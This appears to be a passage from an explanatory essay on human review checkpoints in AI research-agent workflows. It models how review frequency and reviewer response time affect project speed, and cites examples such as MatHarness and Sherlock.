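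An AI auditor made the most important correction in the project. The draft claimed that the shape of the surface reversed the effect of one molecule, formate. The auditor pointed out that the two surfaces it compared also carried different amounts of formate. Human input came after this, when a person approved moving computing time to a fairer comparison, which overturned the claim.

Fei and colleagues' distinction helps people decide whether to automate a correction. If turning a correction into a tested rule takes two hours and the rule saves 20 minutes on each project, it takes six projects to recover the time. A preference that applies to only one report isn't worth turning into a rule. In the sea-temperature project that Chen and colleagues describe, the note about the page limit could become a rule, but the decision to reject synthetic data couldn't.

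### Whether people slow the work down

The main objection to checkpoints is that they slow the agent down. An agent can work all night, but at a checkpoint it may have to wait for someone who is asleep, in a meeting or slow to answer messages. This is partly why Karpathy advises removing yourself as the bottleneck.

In the model of 20 judgement calls, whether the objection holds depends on how quickly the person responds. Suppose each call takes the agent ten minutes and the loop stops during every review. Reviewing every five calls saves 30 calls, or five hours, compared with reviewing only at the end, but adds two or three waits. The project therefore finishes sooner with reviews every five calls if the person responds within about two hours. Reviewing every call is faster still only if the person responds within about three minutes.

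Faster agents lose more work while they wait for a person. If each call takes one minute, the two-hour limit on response time falls to about 13 minutes, and few people can respond that quickly all day. More accurate agents also need fewer checkpoints. Both trends favour stopping less often, as long as the agents' remaining mistakes don't become very hard to fix later.

The loop doesn't always have to stop for human review. *Sherlock* lets later steps begin while an automated check is still running, which shortened some workflows by up to 48.7%. An agent waiting for a person could do the same, though it might have to discard the work it did in the meantime. This makes sense for a literature search that will be useful whatever the person decides, but not for sending a survey to customers. People can also schedule checkpoints around their own day. If the experiments run all night, someone can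 review the plan at five o'clock and the first results at nine the next morning without delaying the agent.

MatHarness suggests that a project can include human decisions and still be fast. The project took about two weeks, and the scientists who collaborated on it estimated that an experienced PhD researcher would need one to two months for a comparable one. Nobody ran the project without the nine approvals to see how much time they added. In Prolific's trial, the conversation took five minutes, whereas the loop had spent eight hours without beating the untrained model.

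Reviewer time becomes a more serious limit when one person oversees many loops. If each project needs five reviews of 15 minutes, 30 projects take up almost a full working week. Software can take over some of these reviews, and projects with a reliable automatic check may need none. For the rest, starting more projects without adding reviewers means that each project gets less attention or that finished reports wait for review.
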